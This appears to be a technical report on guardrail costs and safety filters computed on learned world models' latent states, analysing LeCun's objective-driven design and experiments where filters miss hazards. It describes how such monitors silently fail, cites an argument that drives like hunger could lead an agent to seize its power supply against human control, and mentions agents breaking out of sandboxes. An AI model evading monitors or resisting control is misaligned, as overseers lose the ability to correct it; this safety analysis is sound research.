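# Guardrail costs computed on a world model's predicted states

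## How a guardrail cost is computed on predicted states

A guardrail cost is a function that assigns a high penalty to predicted situations that an AI system's designers regard as harmful. It is part of a system that plans its actions. Before acting, the system predicts the results of various action sequences, scores each prediction, and carries out the start of the sequence with the best score. The predictions come from a world model, a network that has learned to compute the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. One part of the score measures progress towards a goal, and another part, the guardrail cost, is meant to rule out harm.

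Control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s, a method they call model-predictive control. In the classical version, they derive the model from physics, so each variable has a known meaning, such as a position in metres. In newer systems, a neural network learns both the model and the variables. The guardrail cost is then computed from unlabelled numbers that describe a predicted situation. Whether a low cost means low harm depends on every step that produces those numbers from the real world.

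### LeCun's objective-driven design

Yann LeCun's widely discussed position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent with six modules. The perception module contains the encoder, a network that turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state, which is a list of numbers representing the situation. The world model contains the predictor, which computes the next latent state. The cost module scores states, and the actor, which this report calls the planner, searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

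The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. Designers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, and training does not change it. LeCun argues that it must stay fixed because otherwise the agent's behaviour could collapse or drift towards something bad. For a robot, it might include terms for mechanical overload, dangerous heat, a low battery or the pain of nearby people. The critic is a trainable network that estimates future intrinsic cost, so the planner doesn't have to simulate every later step. LeCun trains it on stored pairs of a past state and the intrinsic cost some time later. Some of these pairs may come from states the world model imagined during planning, so the world model's errors can also enter the critic.

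LeCun uses the term "guardrail" prominently in his later talks. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, divides the objectives into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and guardrail objectives, immutable terms that ensure safety. The guardrail costs apply to the whole predicted trajectory, so a plan that ends well but passes through a harmful state still incurs a penalty.

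LeCun argues for the safety of this design by contrasting it with language models, which produce one token (a word or part of a word) after another. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is about 37 percent when e is one percent and n is 100. LeCun concludes that such models are not controllable without a major redesign. (The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one, and models that check and revise their own work satisfy neither assumption.) An objective-driven system instead chooses every planned action through a search that includes the guardrail. Safety comes from the design rather than from later fine-tuning, and the slides conclude that guardrail objectives can make systems "safe by construction". In remarks that Crest Africa reported, LeCun described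 hardwiring the architecture so that a system can only act towards the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails, and gave "don't run people over" as an example of a simple guardrail. The Harvard slides compare writing objectives to making laws, which societies already have practice in.

This argument shows that the planner will tend to avoid actions with a high guardrail cost. Concluding that the planner is safe requires a second premise, that the cost is high whenever the outcome would be harmful. LeCun does not claim to have established this premise, and the same Harvard slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve.

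Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary that came out a few months before the paper, also lists the training of the critic, the construction of the configurator and the use of the memory as undefined. The largest gap for safety is the content of the intrinsic cost. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, collected the paper's passages on the subject and found a few sentences of examples, with no pseudocode and no argument that an agent with such a cost would be controllable or kind. Byrnes does not say that the task is impossible, but he argues that nobody yet knows which function to write and that the question is too important to leave for later with the other details.

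Planning is slow, so LeCun also gives the agent a reactive mode that bypasses the guardrail. In this mode, a policy network maps the current latent state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost. The agent trains this network to imitate actions that the planner found earlier, so any caution the network learns from them may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. The claim of safety by construction therefore covers only planned actions.

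### The computation step by step

In planning mode the calculation runs as follows.

1. The encoder E computes a latent state from the current observation: z(0) = E(x(0)).
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions a(0), a(1), …, a(T−1).
3. The predictor f computes a rollout, a chain in which each predicted state is the input for the next: z(t+1) = f(z(t), a(t)).
4. The cost functions score the predicted states, and the scores add up to a total:

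   J = Σ [ C_task(z(t)) + λ · C_guard(z(t)) ], summed over t = 1, …, T

5. The planner alters the actions to lower J and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds no better sequence.
6. The system carries out the first action, takes a new observation and starts again from step 1.

The number λ (lambda) sets how much progress offsets a given amount of harm. LeCun's slides show boxes and arrows but no formula, and the weighted sum is the usual way to write what they depict. In the diagrams, the task cost applies only to the last predicted state, which is equivalent to setting C_task to zero for the earlier ones.

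For step 5 the planner can use any search method. If all the networks are differentiable, it can compute how a small change in each action would change J, then adjust the actions to reduce J. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, stress that the system, unlike trial-and-error reinforcement learning, can find an action's cost without taking the action. This is a safety benefit because a robot can reject a dangerous movement without trying it. Taking no real action also means that no new information from the world enters the calculation between steps 1 and 6.

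LeCun's preferred world model is a JEPA, short for Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel of the next frame. A JEPA predicts only the latent state of the next frame. During training the encoder processes two successive observations, the predictor tries to compute the second latent state from the first and the action, and the loss is the mismatch plus a regularising term:

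loss = ‖ f(E(x(t)), a(t)) − E(x(t+1)) ‖² + R

Without R, training has a useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder makes prediction perfect by giving every image the same latent state. The regulariser forces the latent states to vary and carry information. One method, VICReg, keeps the variance of each component above a threshold and makes the components as independent as possible. Other JEPAs avoid collapse in other ways, such as computing the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. No term in the loss refers to harm, and, as Meta AI explain, the encoder may drop information that is hard to predict. LeCun counts this as a strength because a driver does not need to predict the position of each leaf on the trees along the road.

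The running example is a kitchen robot that carries a knife. Let d be the distance in metres from the blade to the nearest person, and let the guardrail cost be max(0, 1 − d). The cost is zero when the blade is at least a metre from everyone and rises linearly to 1 at contact. LeCun's paper lists wielding dangerous tools among the situations in which the intrinsic cost should be high.

Suppose the robot plans to carry the knife across the room. The rollout contains three states, with predicted distances of 1.8, 1.4 and 1.2 metres. The guardrail cost is zero for all three, so the guardrail does not affect the choice. But the person turns towards the counter, and the actual distances are 1.8, 1.1 and 0.6 metres. The last state should have had a guardrail cost of 0.4.

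| Step | Predicted d | Cost from prediction | Real d | Cost from real distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 m | 0 | 1.8 m | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 m | 0 | 1.1 m | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 m | 0 | 0.6 m | 0.4 |

The cost formula and the planner's arithmetic are both correct here, but the example leaves out a step. A latent state has no entry labelled d, so someone has to build a readout, a function that estimates the distance from the latent state. The readout is usually a trained network too.

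Re-planning reduces the effect of the prediction error. The robot carries out only the first action of its plan before taking a new camera image, and at step 2 the image shows a distance of 1.1 metres where the model had predicted 1.4. A new plan from there may well avoid the third state. How much this helps depends on whether the encoder captures the difference and whether the arm can still stop.

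### Penalties and constraints

A weighted guardrail cost is a penalty, and other terms can outweigh it. Suppose the model predicts the knife robot's movements correctly, and the direct route has a guardrail cost of 0.4 while a detour has none. The detour takes longer and adds 3 units of task cost. With a weight of λ = 5, the direct route's penalty is 2, which is less than 3, so the planner chooses that route and moves the blade past the person. With λ = 10, the penalty is 4 and the planner chooses the detour. For any fixed λ, a large enough saving in task cost will still outweigh the penalty.

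With a hard constraint, the planner instead discards every plan in which C_guard(z(t)) exceeds zero at any step, however much time the plan would save. Sometimes, as in a narrow kitchen, no plan is permissible, and the robot needs a fallback such as standing still. A constraint removes the trade-off, but the planner still depends on the predictions. With predicted distances of 1.8, 1.4 and 1.2 metres, the harmful plan satisfies the constraint.

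LeCun's texts treat guardrails both as constraints and as costs. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University, describes actions as the result of a search "subject to safety guardrails" and guardrail objectives as implementing safety constraints, but its diagrams label those objectives as costs. In the 2022 paper, guardrails can only be penalties, because LeCun defines the intrinsic cost as a weighted sum of separate terms. The configurator sets the weights so that the agent can attend to different subgoals at different times. Although the terms themselves are immutable, the knife term has almost no effect if the configurator sets its weight close to zero.

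Byrnes points out that the paper puts hunger, pain and curiosity into the same intrinsic cost as empathy. He argues that the first three give an agent reasons to resist human control. For example, if people might decline to recharge it, the agent can lower its expected hunger by taking control of its power supply. He sees no strong reason to expect terms such as empathy to outweigh these incentives. He also argues that removing the three terms would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be essential to learning and many ordinary goals create similar incentives. Other terms could not outweigh a strict constraint, but someone would have to be able to specify what it should forbid.

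Uncertainty about the future complicates both versions. LeCun adds a variable to the predictor, and varying it produces a range of plausible next states. The planner can then minimise either the average cost or the worst cost across those states. For the knife, minimising the worst cost is the sensible choice, though it protects only against futures that the model can generate.

### Safety filters and calibrated margins

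The implemented methods most similar to LeCun's guardrail are safety filters from control theory and robotics. A safety filter checks each action proposed by a separate controller, which handles the task itself. If the filter predicts that an action will lead to a failure, it substitutes a backup action. Recent versions make these predictions in the latent space of a learned world model.

Such a filter has three parts. The first is a failure classifier l(z), which engineers train on labelled examples. It is positive for safe states and negative for failures, and its size is the safety margin. The second is the safety value V(z), the lowest margin that the system will still reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on:

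V(z) = min { l(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

The worst margin from the current state onward is the smaller of the current margin and the worst future margin under the best available action. The third part is the backup action, which is the action a that maximizes V(f(z, a)). The filter allows a proposed action if the safety value of the state it leads to is above zero, or above a small threshold.

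The safety value can be negative while a guardrail cost on the present state is still zero. Take l = d − 1 for the knife robot, and suppose the blade is 1.2 metres from a person while the arm is swinging fast. The margin is 0.2, so the guardrail cost is zero. If full braking can stop the arm only at 0.9 metres, the safety value is already −0.1, and the backup action should have started earlier. A planner with a long enough rollout would also predict this violation, but V expresses it in one number. LeCun's critic similarly summarises trouble further ahead.

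A filter behaves like a constraint, since better task performance cannot offset a failed safety check. But it still computes l and V on latent states, and it guards only against the type of failure that someone labeled.

Conformal calibration sets a safety band for prediction errors, with a stated limit on how often errors will exceed it. Engineers measure the model's error on cases not used for training and make the band wide enough to cover most of those errors. Suppose they record the largest amount by which the model overestimated the distance in each of nine runs of the knife robot. In metres, the results are 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.30. They set the band at 0.30. The error in a tenth run is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten, so the chance that it exceeds all nine earlier ones is at most one in ten. In general, for n calibration runs and an accepted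 error rate α, the band is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

The guardrail can now subtract the band from each predicted distance. A prediction of 1.2 metres becomes 0.9, and the cost rises from zero to 0.1, which is enough to make the planner look for a better plan. In the run above, the true overestimate was 0.6 metres, twice the band, so this run would be one of the misses the method allows. The one-in-ten limit is an average over all runs, so the misses could still cluster in the runs that matter most, such as those with a child in the room.

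The reasoning about ranks assumes exchangeability, meaning that new cases arise in the same way as the calibration cases, so any order of the ten runs would have been equally likely. A major advantage of the method is that it requires no knowledge of how the network works. The assumption fails when the robot moves to a different kitchen. It can also fail when the planner proposes movements unlike those in the nine recorded runs, because the guarantee then covers a kind of case the robot no longer meets.

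### The chain and its faults

The camera produces an observation, the encoder turns it into a latent state, the predictor extends that state into the future, the cost function scores the result, and the planner uses the score to choose a plan. If training continues after designers have fixed the guardrail, it can change the encoder and predictor that the guardrail relies on. A fault at any of these points can lead the planner to choose a plan that has a low cost but still causes harm.

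| Link | Fault | Example with the knife |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and encoder | Missing information: the latent state omits something relevant to harm | A hand behind a cupboard door leaves no trace in the latent state |
| Predictor | Wrong prediction: an error at one step carries over into the next | The rollout has the person standing still, and the person steps forward |
| Cost function | Misjudgement: the latent state is correct and the score is wrong | The robot tips burning oil over someone while the blade stays two metres away |
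| Planner | Selection of errors: the search favours plans whose cost the model underestimates | Among a thousand movements, the planner picks one with a greatly overestimated distance |
| Later training | Latent drift: the same latent state comes to stand for a different situation | After an update, the fixed readout gives 1.5 metres when the blade is at 0.5 |
| Later training | Ontology shift: the categories and variables of the model change | The model stops representing "person" as one object, and the readout has nothing to measure from |

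LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost be immutable. Byrnes has asked how a fixed cost is supposed to work when the latent variables it is computed on keep changing (latent drift).

Misjudgement by the cost function is the one fault in the table that would remain even with a perfect world model and no further training. Knife distance is a narrow proxy for harm and misses the burning oil. A broader cost has errors of its own. Byrnes offers what he admits is a guess at how LeCun's remarks on empathy might work in practice. In his version, people rate video frames from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether those nearby feel joy, whether the robot has company, whether someone is praising it and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a network on the ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people to beds and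 keeps them on morphine and heroin until they thank it constantly. The scene would probably get the highest rating on the first four questions and the lowest on pain, so the cost would be low even if the world model predicted the scene perfectly. Byrnes says that an agent with this cost would not necessarily pursue such a scene, but that the design gives no strong reason to think it would not.

The most troublesome of these cases are silent failures, in which the guardrail cost is low for a harmful outcome and no routine signal shows that anything is wrong. Routine signals are the quantities engineers already look at, such as the training loss, the task completion rate and the difference between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next observation. In the knife robot example, if the encoder represents the person well at step 2, the difference between 1.4 and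 1.1 metres shows up as a prediction error. This warns an operator who monitors that error, though the warning may come too late to prevent the failure. If the encoder has left out the person's outstretched arm, the predicted and observed latent states agree because the arm is missing from both. The prediction error is small, the guardrail cost is zero and the robot finishes its task, so the injury is the only evidence of the failure.

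### The programme in late 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and now pursues the design at his own company, AMI Labs (short for advanced machine intelligence). The company is based in Paris and, according to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, is building world models for industry. The Brown lecture of April 2026 lists healthcare, manufacturing, cars, aerospace and defence as the intended fields, and gives a jet engine with its thousand-odd sensors as an example of a system to model. The properties the company aims for include "controllable and safe".

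On one slide of that lecture, LeCun contrasts two ways of building an agent and identifies planning with a world model as the way AMI Labs' agents work. The slide's diagram contains a perception module, a world model and a task objective, but no guardrail. Guardrail objectives appear on the slides that follow, under the heading of a long-term vision. LeCun also presents robot-planning results from DINO-WM, a world model built on a pretrained image encoder. The diagram for that system has a single cost, the distance between the last predicted state and the target state. Diagrams in a talk may leave things out, so these do not prove that the company's own systems lack guardrails.

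Neither the Harvard nor the Brown slides present a working system with a guardrail against harm in general. LeCun's concrete rules, about heat, overload, dangerous tools and running people over, are mostly narrow and physical. The 2022 paper proposes broader cost terms, such as finding people's pain unpleasant, but gives no method for computing them. Safety filters are more developed, and they prevent failures that someone has defined and labelled beforehand.

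LeCun's recent public statements on safety do not describe how a guardrail cost would work, though one of them is relevant. In a post on 22 November, quoted in NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), he accused Anthropic's chief executive of exaggerating the dangers of AI to get open models outlawed. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed him after several incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. He blamed leaky sandboxes and poor oversight and called the incidents totally preventable. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. That remark is relevant to guardrail costs because a planner that minimises its objective also does exactly what its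 designers asked, and they have not asked it to avoid any harm that the predicted cost fails to register.

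## What the latent state leaves out

A guardrail cost depends on the real situation only through the latent state. If the encoder gives two situations the same latent state, they get the same cost, even when one is harmless and the other ends in an injury. No later step can correct this. The predictor computes the same rollout for both, so the planner has no basis for choosing different plans. Increasing the weight λ leaves the two costs equal, and a hard constraint either permits both situations or forbids both.

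### Fibers

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) write Φ(x) for the latent state that results when a real situation x passes through the sensor and then the encoder. The fiber of a latent state z is the set of all situations x with Φ(x) = z. A fiber is contaminated for an action u if u is safe in one of its situations and leads to a failure in another.

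A safety filter that works on latent states is a function r(z, u) that accepts or refuses the action u. It must fail on a contaminated fiber, where two situations x and x′ have the same latent state, Φ(x) = Φ(x′), but different correct decisions about u. Because r depends on the situation only through its latent state, r(Φ(x), u) = r(Φ(x′), u), so r is wrong about at least one of them.

The proof holds however engineers built r, so it covers a penalty, a failure classifier, the safety value V and any monitor that computes its alarm from latent states and actions. More training data for the classifier will not help, and the designer can only choose which error to make. Suppose the knife robot is about to swing its arm over a counter, and its latent state is the same whether or not a child's hand is resting there. If the filter accepts the swing, the robot will sometimes cut the child, and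 if the filter refuses it, the robot will often stop in front of an empty counter.

### What the sensor missed and what the encoder dropped

Information can be lost at two points on the way to the latent state. The first is the observation. If two situations produce the same observation, an encoder that receives only that observation gives them the same latent state. For example, a hand behind a closed cupboard door changes no pixel in the camera image, so no encoder can represent the hand from that image alone. The designers would have to add another sensor or give the encoder earlier images from before the door closed.

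The encoder may instead discard a hand that is visible in the image. In that case, a different encoder can recover the hand from the same image. The guardrail cost is equally low in both cases, so engineers can't tell from it whether to buy a sensor or retrain the encoder.

### How much safety can vary within a fiber

Sharing a latent state does limited damage if the situations on a fiber are almost equally safe. In an earlier paper, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure the variation with a quantity they call the fiber defect. Let h(x) be the true safety margin in situation x, and choose one reference situation x_z on each fiber. The defect is

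D(z) = max over x in the fiber of z of [ h(x_z) − h(x) ]

It is the largest amount by which true safety can fall below the reference while the latent state stays the same (strictly, the supremum over situations the system can reach).

For the knife robot, let the margin h be the distance from the blade to the nearest part of a person, minus one metre. Suppose the encoder records the position of the person's body but not of their arms. In the reference situation, the arms hang down and the distance is 1.4 metres, so the margin is 0.4. An outstretched arm could bring the person 0.7 metres closer to the blade, so the defect is 0.7 and the true margin could be as low as −0.3. A guardrail that allows for this has to keep the blade at least 1.7 metres from the body as the encoder records it.

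This margin is added to the allowance for wrong predictions. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already shown when a safety guarantee for latent states carries over to the real system. That paper's margin grows with the error of the latent dynamics, but the fiber defect can be large even when that error is zero.

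Sometimes no margin is large enough. Mootz and colleagues construct a system with two variables, of which the encoder keeps only one. That variable stays at zero, and the predictor forecasts this perfectly. The hidden variable grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero, and safety falls as it grows. Two runs, one starting with the hidden variable at zero and the other slightly above it, produce identical latent states and actions forever. The first run stays safe, while the second becomes arbitrarily unsafe. No monitor that uses only latent states and actions can distinguish them, even with a record of the whole run.

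The impossibility depends on the hidden variable never influencing the latent state, growing without limit, and continuing to reduce safety as it grows. If a hidden disturbance dies away by itself, the defect stays finite and a margin can cover it. A finite margin also suffices if the effect on safety levels off.

Their more physical example is a cart that balances a pole on a track extending two metres to either side of the centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity and drops the cart's position and speed. In one run the cart starts at rest in the centre, and in another it starts at 1.5 metres, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The latent states and prediction errors match throughout, but the first cart leaves the track after 9.0 seconds and the second leaves at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

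The same paper also tests trained encoders on the cart, 30 with an extra loss term that makes the cart's position recoverable from the latent state and 30 without it. The encoders trained with the extra term had a slightly higher average prediction error (1.29 against 0.96), so selecting by prediction error would not have favored them. Their estimated fiber defect was far lower, with a median of 0.032 against 0.803. The networks are small and receive the cart's physical state rather than images, and the defects are estimated from samples. The results still show that an encoder can predict well and be a poor basis for a guardrail.

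### Why prediction training does not preserve what matters for safety

The JEPA loss has no term for harm, so when the latent space is too small to hold everything in the image, the encoder gives no priority to information about danger.

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, demonstrated the problem using videos of a single dot moving over background noise. They tested whether a simple readout could recover the dot's position from the latent state. The encoders discarded noise that changed in every frame and kept the dot's position, but they lost the position when the noise stayed fixed throughout each video. An encoder that copies fixed noise achieves a perfect score, because the next latent state equals the present one and the noise differs enough between videos to satisfy the regulariser. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a driving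 model might similarly encode cloud patterns and leave out other road users, though they tested only the toy videos.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*. They consider systems with unstable modes, which are directions in which a small disturbance grows until a controller corrects it, and show that the usual JEPA loss can reach its minimum while the encoder discards all of these modes. In their construction, the stable part of the system evolves independently of the unstable part, so an encoder that keeps only the stable part can predict perfectly. Rescaling the encoder's output then gives it the spread that the regulariser requires. A controller that receives only these latent states cannot stabilise the system.

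According to the theorem, this can happen, but the experimental results are mixed on how completely it does. On a simulated cart and pole with camera images, a standard linear controller designed from the usual kind of JEPA failed in all ten trials. Planners that searched through the same model's rollouts succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of trials, so the latent states must have retained much of the seemingly missing information.

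The remedy in that paper is to add a training task in which a network reconstructs the sequence of actions from the first and last latent states, which it can do only if the encoder preserves the effects of those actions. With this added task, the linear controller succeeded every time. For linear systems, Toso and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect, the encoder preserves every direction that the actions can reach within the chosen number of steps. This guarantee is relevant to the robot's own stability, but it doesn't cover things the robot cannot move, such as a child who walks into the kitchen.

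A JEPA can keep a feature that it cannot predict. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) proves that an ideally trained encoder selects a whole set of features. Among the sets that fit in the latent space, it selects the one whose present values carry the most information about that set's own next values. A traffic light that changes at random is unpredictable, but the encoder may keep it because its present colour helps to predict whether a cyclist will stop. By the same reasoning, the encoder can drop a hazard because of an unrelated change elsewhere in the scene. In the paper's experiments on artificial image sequences, strengthening the predictive links within one group of features could push out a competing group whose own behaviour had not changed.

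Training an encoder to ignore irrelevant detail can also remove distinctions that a guardrail needs. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts et al., 2026) makes a world model robust to changed backgrounds by giving similar latent states to situations that evolve in similar ways. The mathematical definition it starts from also compares rewards, which keeps situations with different rewards apart, but the paper omits this term because a JEPA trains without rewards. This worked well for goal-reaching. The omission could matter for a guardrail, because a glass of water and a glass of bleach move and pour in the same way, so they could get similar latent states. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) makes the general point that a latent state can contain enough to predict future observations and still lack distinctions that affect which action is best.

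### Counting the overlap

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state and a safety function, which engineers rarely have outside a simulator. They are more likely to have a log of past actions, each labeled safe or hazard. They cannot find contaminated fibers directly in such a log, because an image encoder almost never produces exactly the same latent state twice. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian therefore group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe entries in the log whose cell also contains a hazard.

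Suppose the knife robot's log has 100 safe movements and 10 hazards, in three cells.

| Cell | Safe movements | Hazards | Decision if no hazard may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nobody near the counter | 50 | 0 | Accept |
| B: person at the counter, arms not represented | 30 | 2 | Refuse |
| C: person within reach of the blade | 20 | 8 | Refuse |

Cells B and C contain all ten hazards and 50 of the 100 safe movements, so the overlap is 0.5. A filter that makes one decision per cell can stop every hazard only by refusing both cells, including those 50 safe movements. If it accepts cell B, it refuses only 20 safe movements but lets two hazards through. Suppose a better encoder represents the arms and splits cell B in two, one part with 28 safe movements and no hazards, the other with two safe movements and both hazards. The overlap falls to 0.22, and the filter can stop every hazard while refusing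 only 22 safe movements.

In general, the overlap is the smallest share of safe entries that a filter making one decision per cell can refuse while accepting none of the logged hazards. The proof uses the same count as the table. A trained classifier can do better because it can draw a boundary through a cell, but it cannot separate safe and hazardous entries that have the same latent state. The overlap also depends on cell size. If each cell held a single entry, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so it is useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution.

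### The navigation experiment

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways of giving a filter the information it needs. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze with one randomly placed block. The encoders receive two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so the block appears only in the images. An action consists of five pushes, and it counts as a hazard if the ball hits the block or a wall during those pushes or while braking afterwards. When the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes.

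The first design trains a classifier on the latent states of an unchanged world model. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training, so that the planner and filter share a latent state that should also reflect safety. The third leaves the world model unchanged and adds a separate safety encoder that learns only from the labels. In all three, conformal calibration set the threshold so that the filter would accept about 2 percent of hazards.

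| Measure | Frozen latent | Labels in world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The scene pairs are the most direct test for a missing hazard. The two scenes in each of the 600 pairs have the same ball, velocity and action. Only the block's position differs, which makes the action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. On the frozen latent, the filter refused the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in the other 116. The block was visible in the images, so the encoder lost the information that distinguished the scenes. The separate encoder recovered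 most of what was lost.

All three filters met the 2 percent target, yet the filter on the frozen latent accepted 15 percent of the hazards that the block caused. The target applies to the average over all hazards, and walls, which never move, caused most of them. A filter can meet such a target by rejecting nearly all wall hazards, even if it detects very few block hazards.

The refusal rates are harder to interpret. The same small classifier, given the full state of the simulation including the block's position, still refused 25.9 percent of safe actions, so missing information accounts for only part of the 30.2 percent refused on the frozen latent. The safety encoder's latent state has 20 numbers, against 192 for the world model's, which may make it easier for a small classifier to use. In the runs with the planner, the separate encoder was clearly the best of the three designs. With its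 filter, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter, while collisions with the block fell from 11 to 1 percent of episodes and collisions with walls from 37 to 6 percent. The other two filters stopped the ball before it reached most goals.

The world model dropped the block partly because of how it was trained. Its training combined prediction with Toso and colleagues' task of reconstructing actions, and the ball's pushes do not move the block. Sobal and colleagues had found that a similar method captures what the agent controls and misses other objects. A JEPA with a conventional regulariser might have kept a block that stands still throughout an episode, for the same reason that it keeps fixed noise. The result supports the claim that a working planner can lack a visible obstacle in its latent states, but it comes from one maze and one world model, so it is weak evidence of how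 often this happens.

A separate encoder is also only a partial fix for the guardrail in LeCun's design, because it needs an observation and there is no camera image of a predicted future. In the maze, it evaluated one proposed action at a time from the current images. To score a whole rollout, it would need its own predictor. Retraining the world model's encoder for safety has a related problem. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that adapting pretrained image encoders during filter training substantially improved collision avoidance, but they could then no longer use the dynamics model, which had learned to predict the old latent states.

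### Melting wax: the estimation gap

The camera in the maze saw the block, but cameras reveal some hazards poorly or too late. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used a real robot arm to study such hazards. They distinguish two failures. In an estimation gap, the observations do not reveal whether the system is violating a safety constraint now. In a prediction gap, the observations reveal a violation once it has happened but do not show beforehand that it is coming.

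In the experiment on the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A colour camera shows melting, which is only loosely related to temperature, while an infrared camera measures the heat. Kim and colleagues trained one world model and filter on colour images alone and another on both colour and infrared. The colour-only filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while the filter with infrared lifted it in all 20.

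Ordinary accuracy would not have given much warning. A simple classifier on the encoded colour images labelled 87.0 percent of moments correctly as safe or unsafe, against 96.9 percent with infrared images. Most moments in such data are safe, so a classifier can score well while missing many of the dangerous ones. Kim and colleagues also estimated the normalised mutual information between the observation X and the safety label Y:

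I(Y; X) / H(Y) = [ H(Y) − H(Y | X) ] / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The ratio is 0 if the observation is uninformative and 1 if it fully determines the label. It was 0.221 for colour and 0.801 for infrared. Balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe moments equal weight, also showed the problem, at 62.6 percent for colour (guessing would give 50) and 98.3 percent for infrared. The mutual information is a lower bound computed from encoded images, so a low value could be due to a poor encoder or a poor sensor.

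The colour-only filter often intervened well before the limit, but its backup action then left the pan on the hotplate, so overlooking danger does not fully explain its failures. When Kim and colleagues gave the colour-only world model a recorded sequence in which the arm lifts the pan, the model wrongly predicted overheating. A backup policy that maximises predicted safety will not favour lifting the pan if the model predicts that lifting it is as dangerous as leaving it there.

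In a simulated version, a vehicle starts on a hot surface and must leave before it overheats, but in the colour images it looks burnt only after it has left. The filter trained with infrared drove the vehicle off in time. The colour-only filter kept it on the hot surface, where it continued to heat up. Staying was the safe choice based on that filter's latent states, because the images never showed any damage while the vehicle was there.

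### Pouring rice: the prediction gap

For the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. A camera cannot show whether the bottle is full until rice comes out, whereas a touch sensor on the gripper can provide evidence of its contents before then. But the camera does show spilled rice, and the normalised mutual information for colour images was 0.962, so by that measure nothing was missing.

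Kim and colleagues ran 50 trials with a full bottle and a control policy they had trained to spill it. The policy issues movements in chunks of 16 steps, and the world model predicted the result of each chunk before the arm moved. For more than half of the chunks that caused a spill, the colour-only model gave a spill a probability below 20 percent. The model with touch sensing did so only once. Unlike prediction errors that grow gradually over a long rollout, this error arose because the colour-only model lacked the decisive fact from the start.

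The wax and rice examples need different checks. Testing whether the latent state reveals present danger detects the missing temperature in the wax example, but the rice model passes because its weakness appears only when its predictions are tested. Both checks need labelled failures, as does the overlap, so like the filters they miss any harm that nobody labelled.

### The price of the remedies

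Extra sensors solve both problems but add cost to every robot. For the wax, Kim and colleagues used the infrared camera only during training. The world model received colour images as input and was trained to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images. The resulting filter made the robot lift the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera.

However, the filter acted early and erratically. It intervened at an average infrared brightness of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.21, on a scale where 0.75 marks overheating. The filter with a working infrared camera intervened at 0.70 on average, with a deviation of 0.07. The normalised mutual information stayed low, at 0.15. The model had apparently learned from training with infrared what lifting does to a hot pan, which is the same in every trial, but it could not determine the temperature of the particular pan in front of the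 camera.

For the rice, they left the world model unchanged and calibrated the filter's threshold. They took 50 recorded spills, noted the highest spill probability the model had predicted for each, and set the threshold so that the filter would accept about 12 percent of spill-causing movements. With 50 spills, their formula selects the sixth-lowest of these probabilities. The resulting threshold was 24 percent for the model with touch sensing. The colour-only model had predicted such low probabilities for some real spills that its threshold had to be 2 percent, so the filter refused any movement with a predicted risk of 2 percent or more.

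| Bottle | Colour only: poured | Colour and touch: poured |
|---|---|---|
| Full (pouring is a failure) | 14% | 14% |
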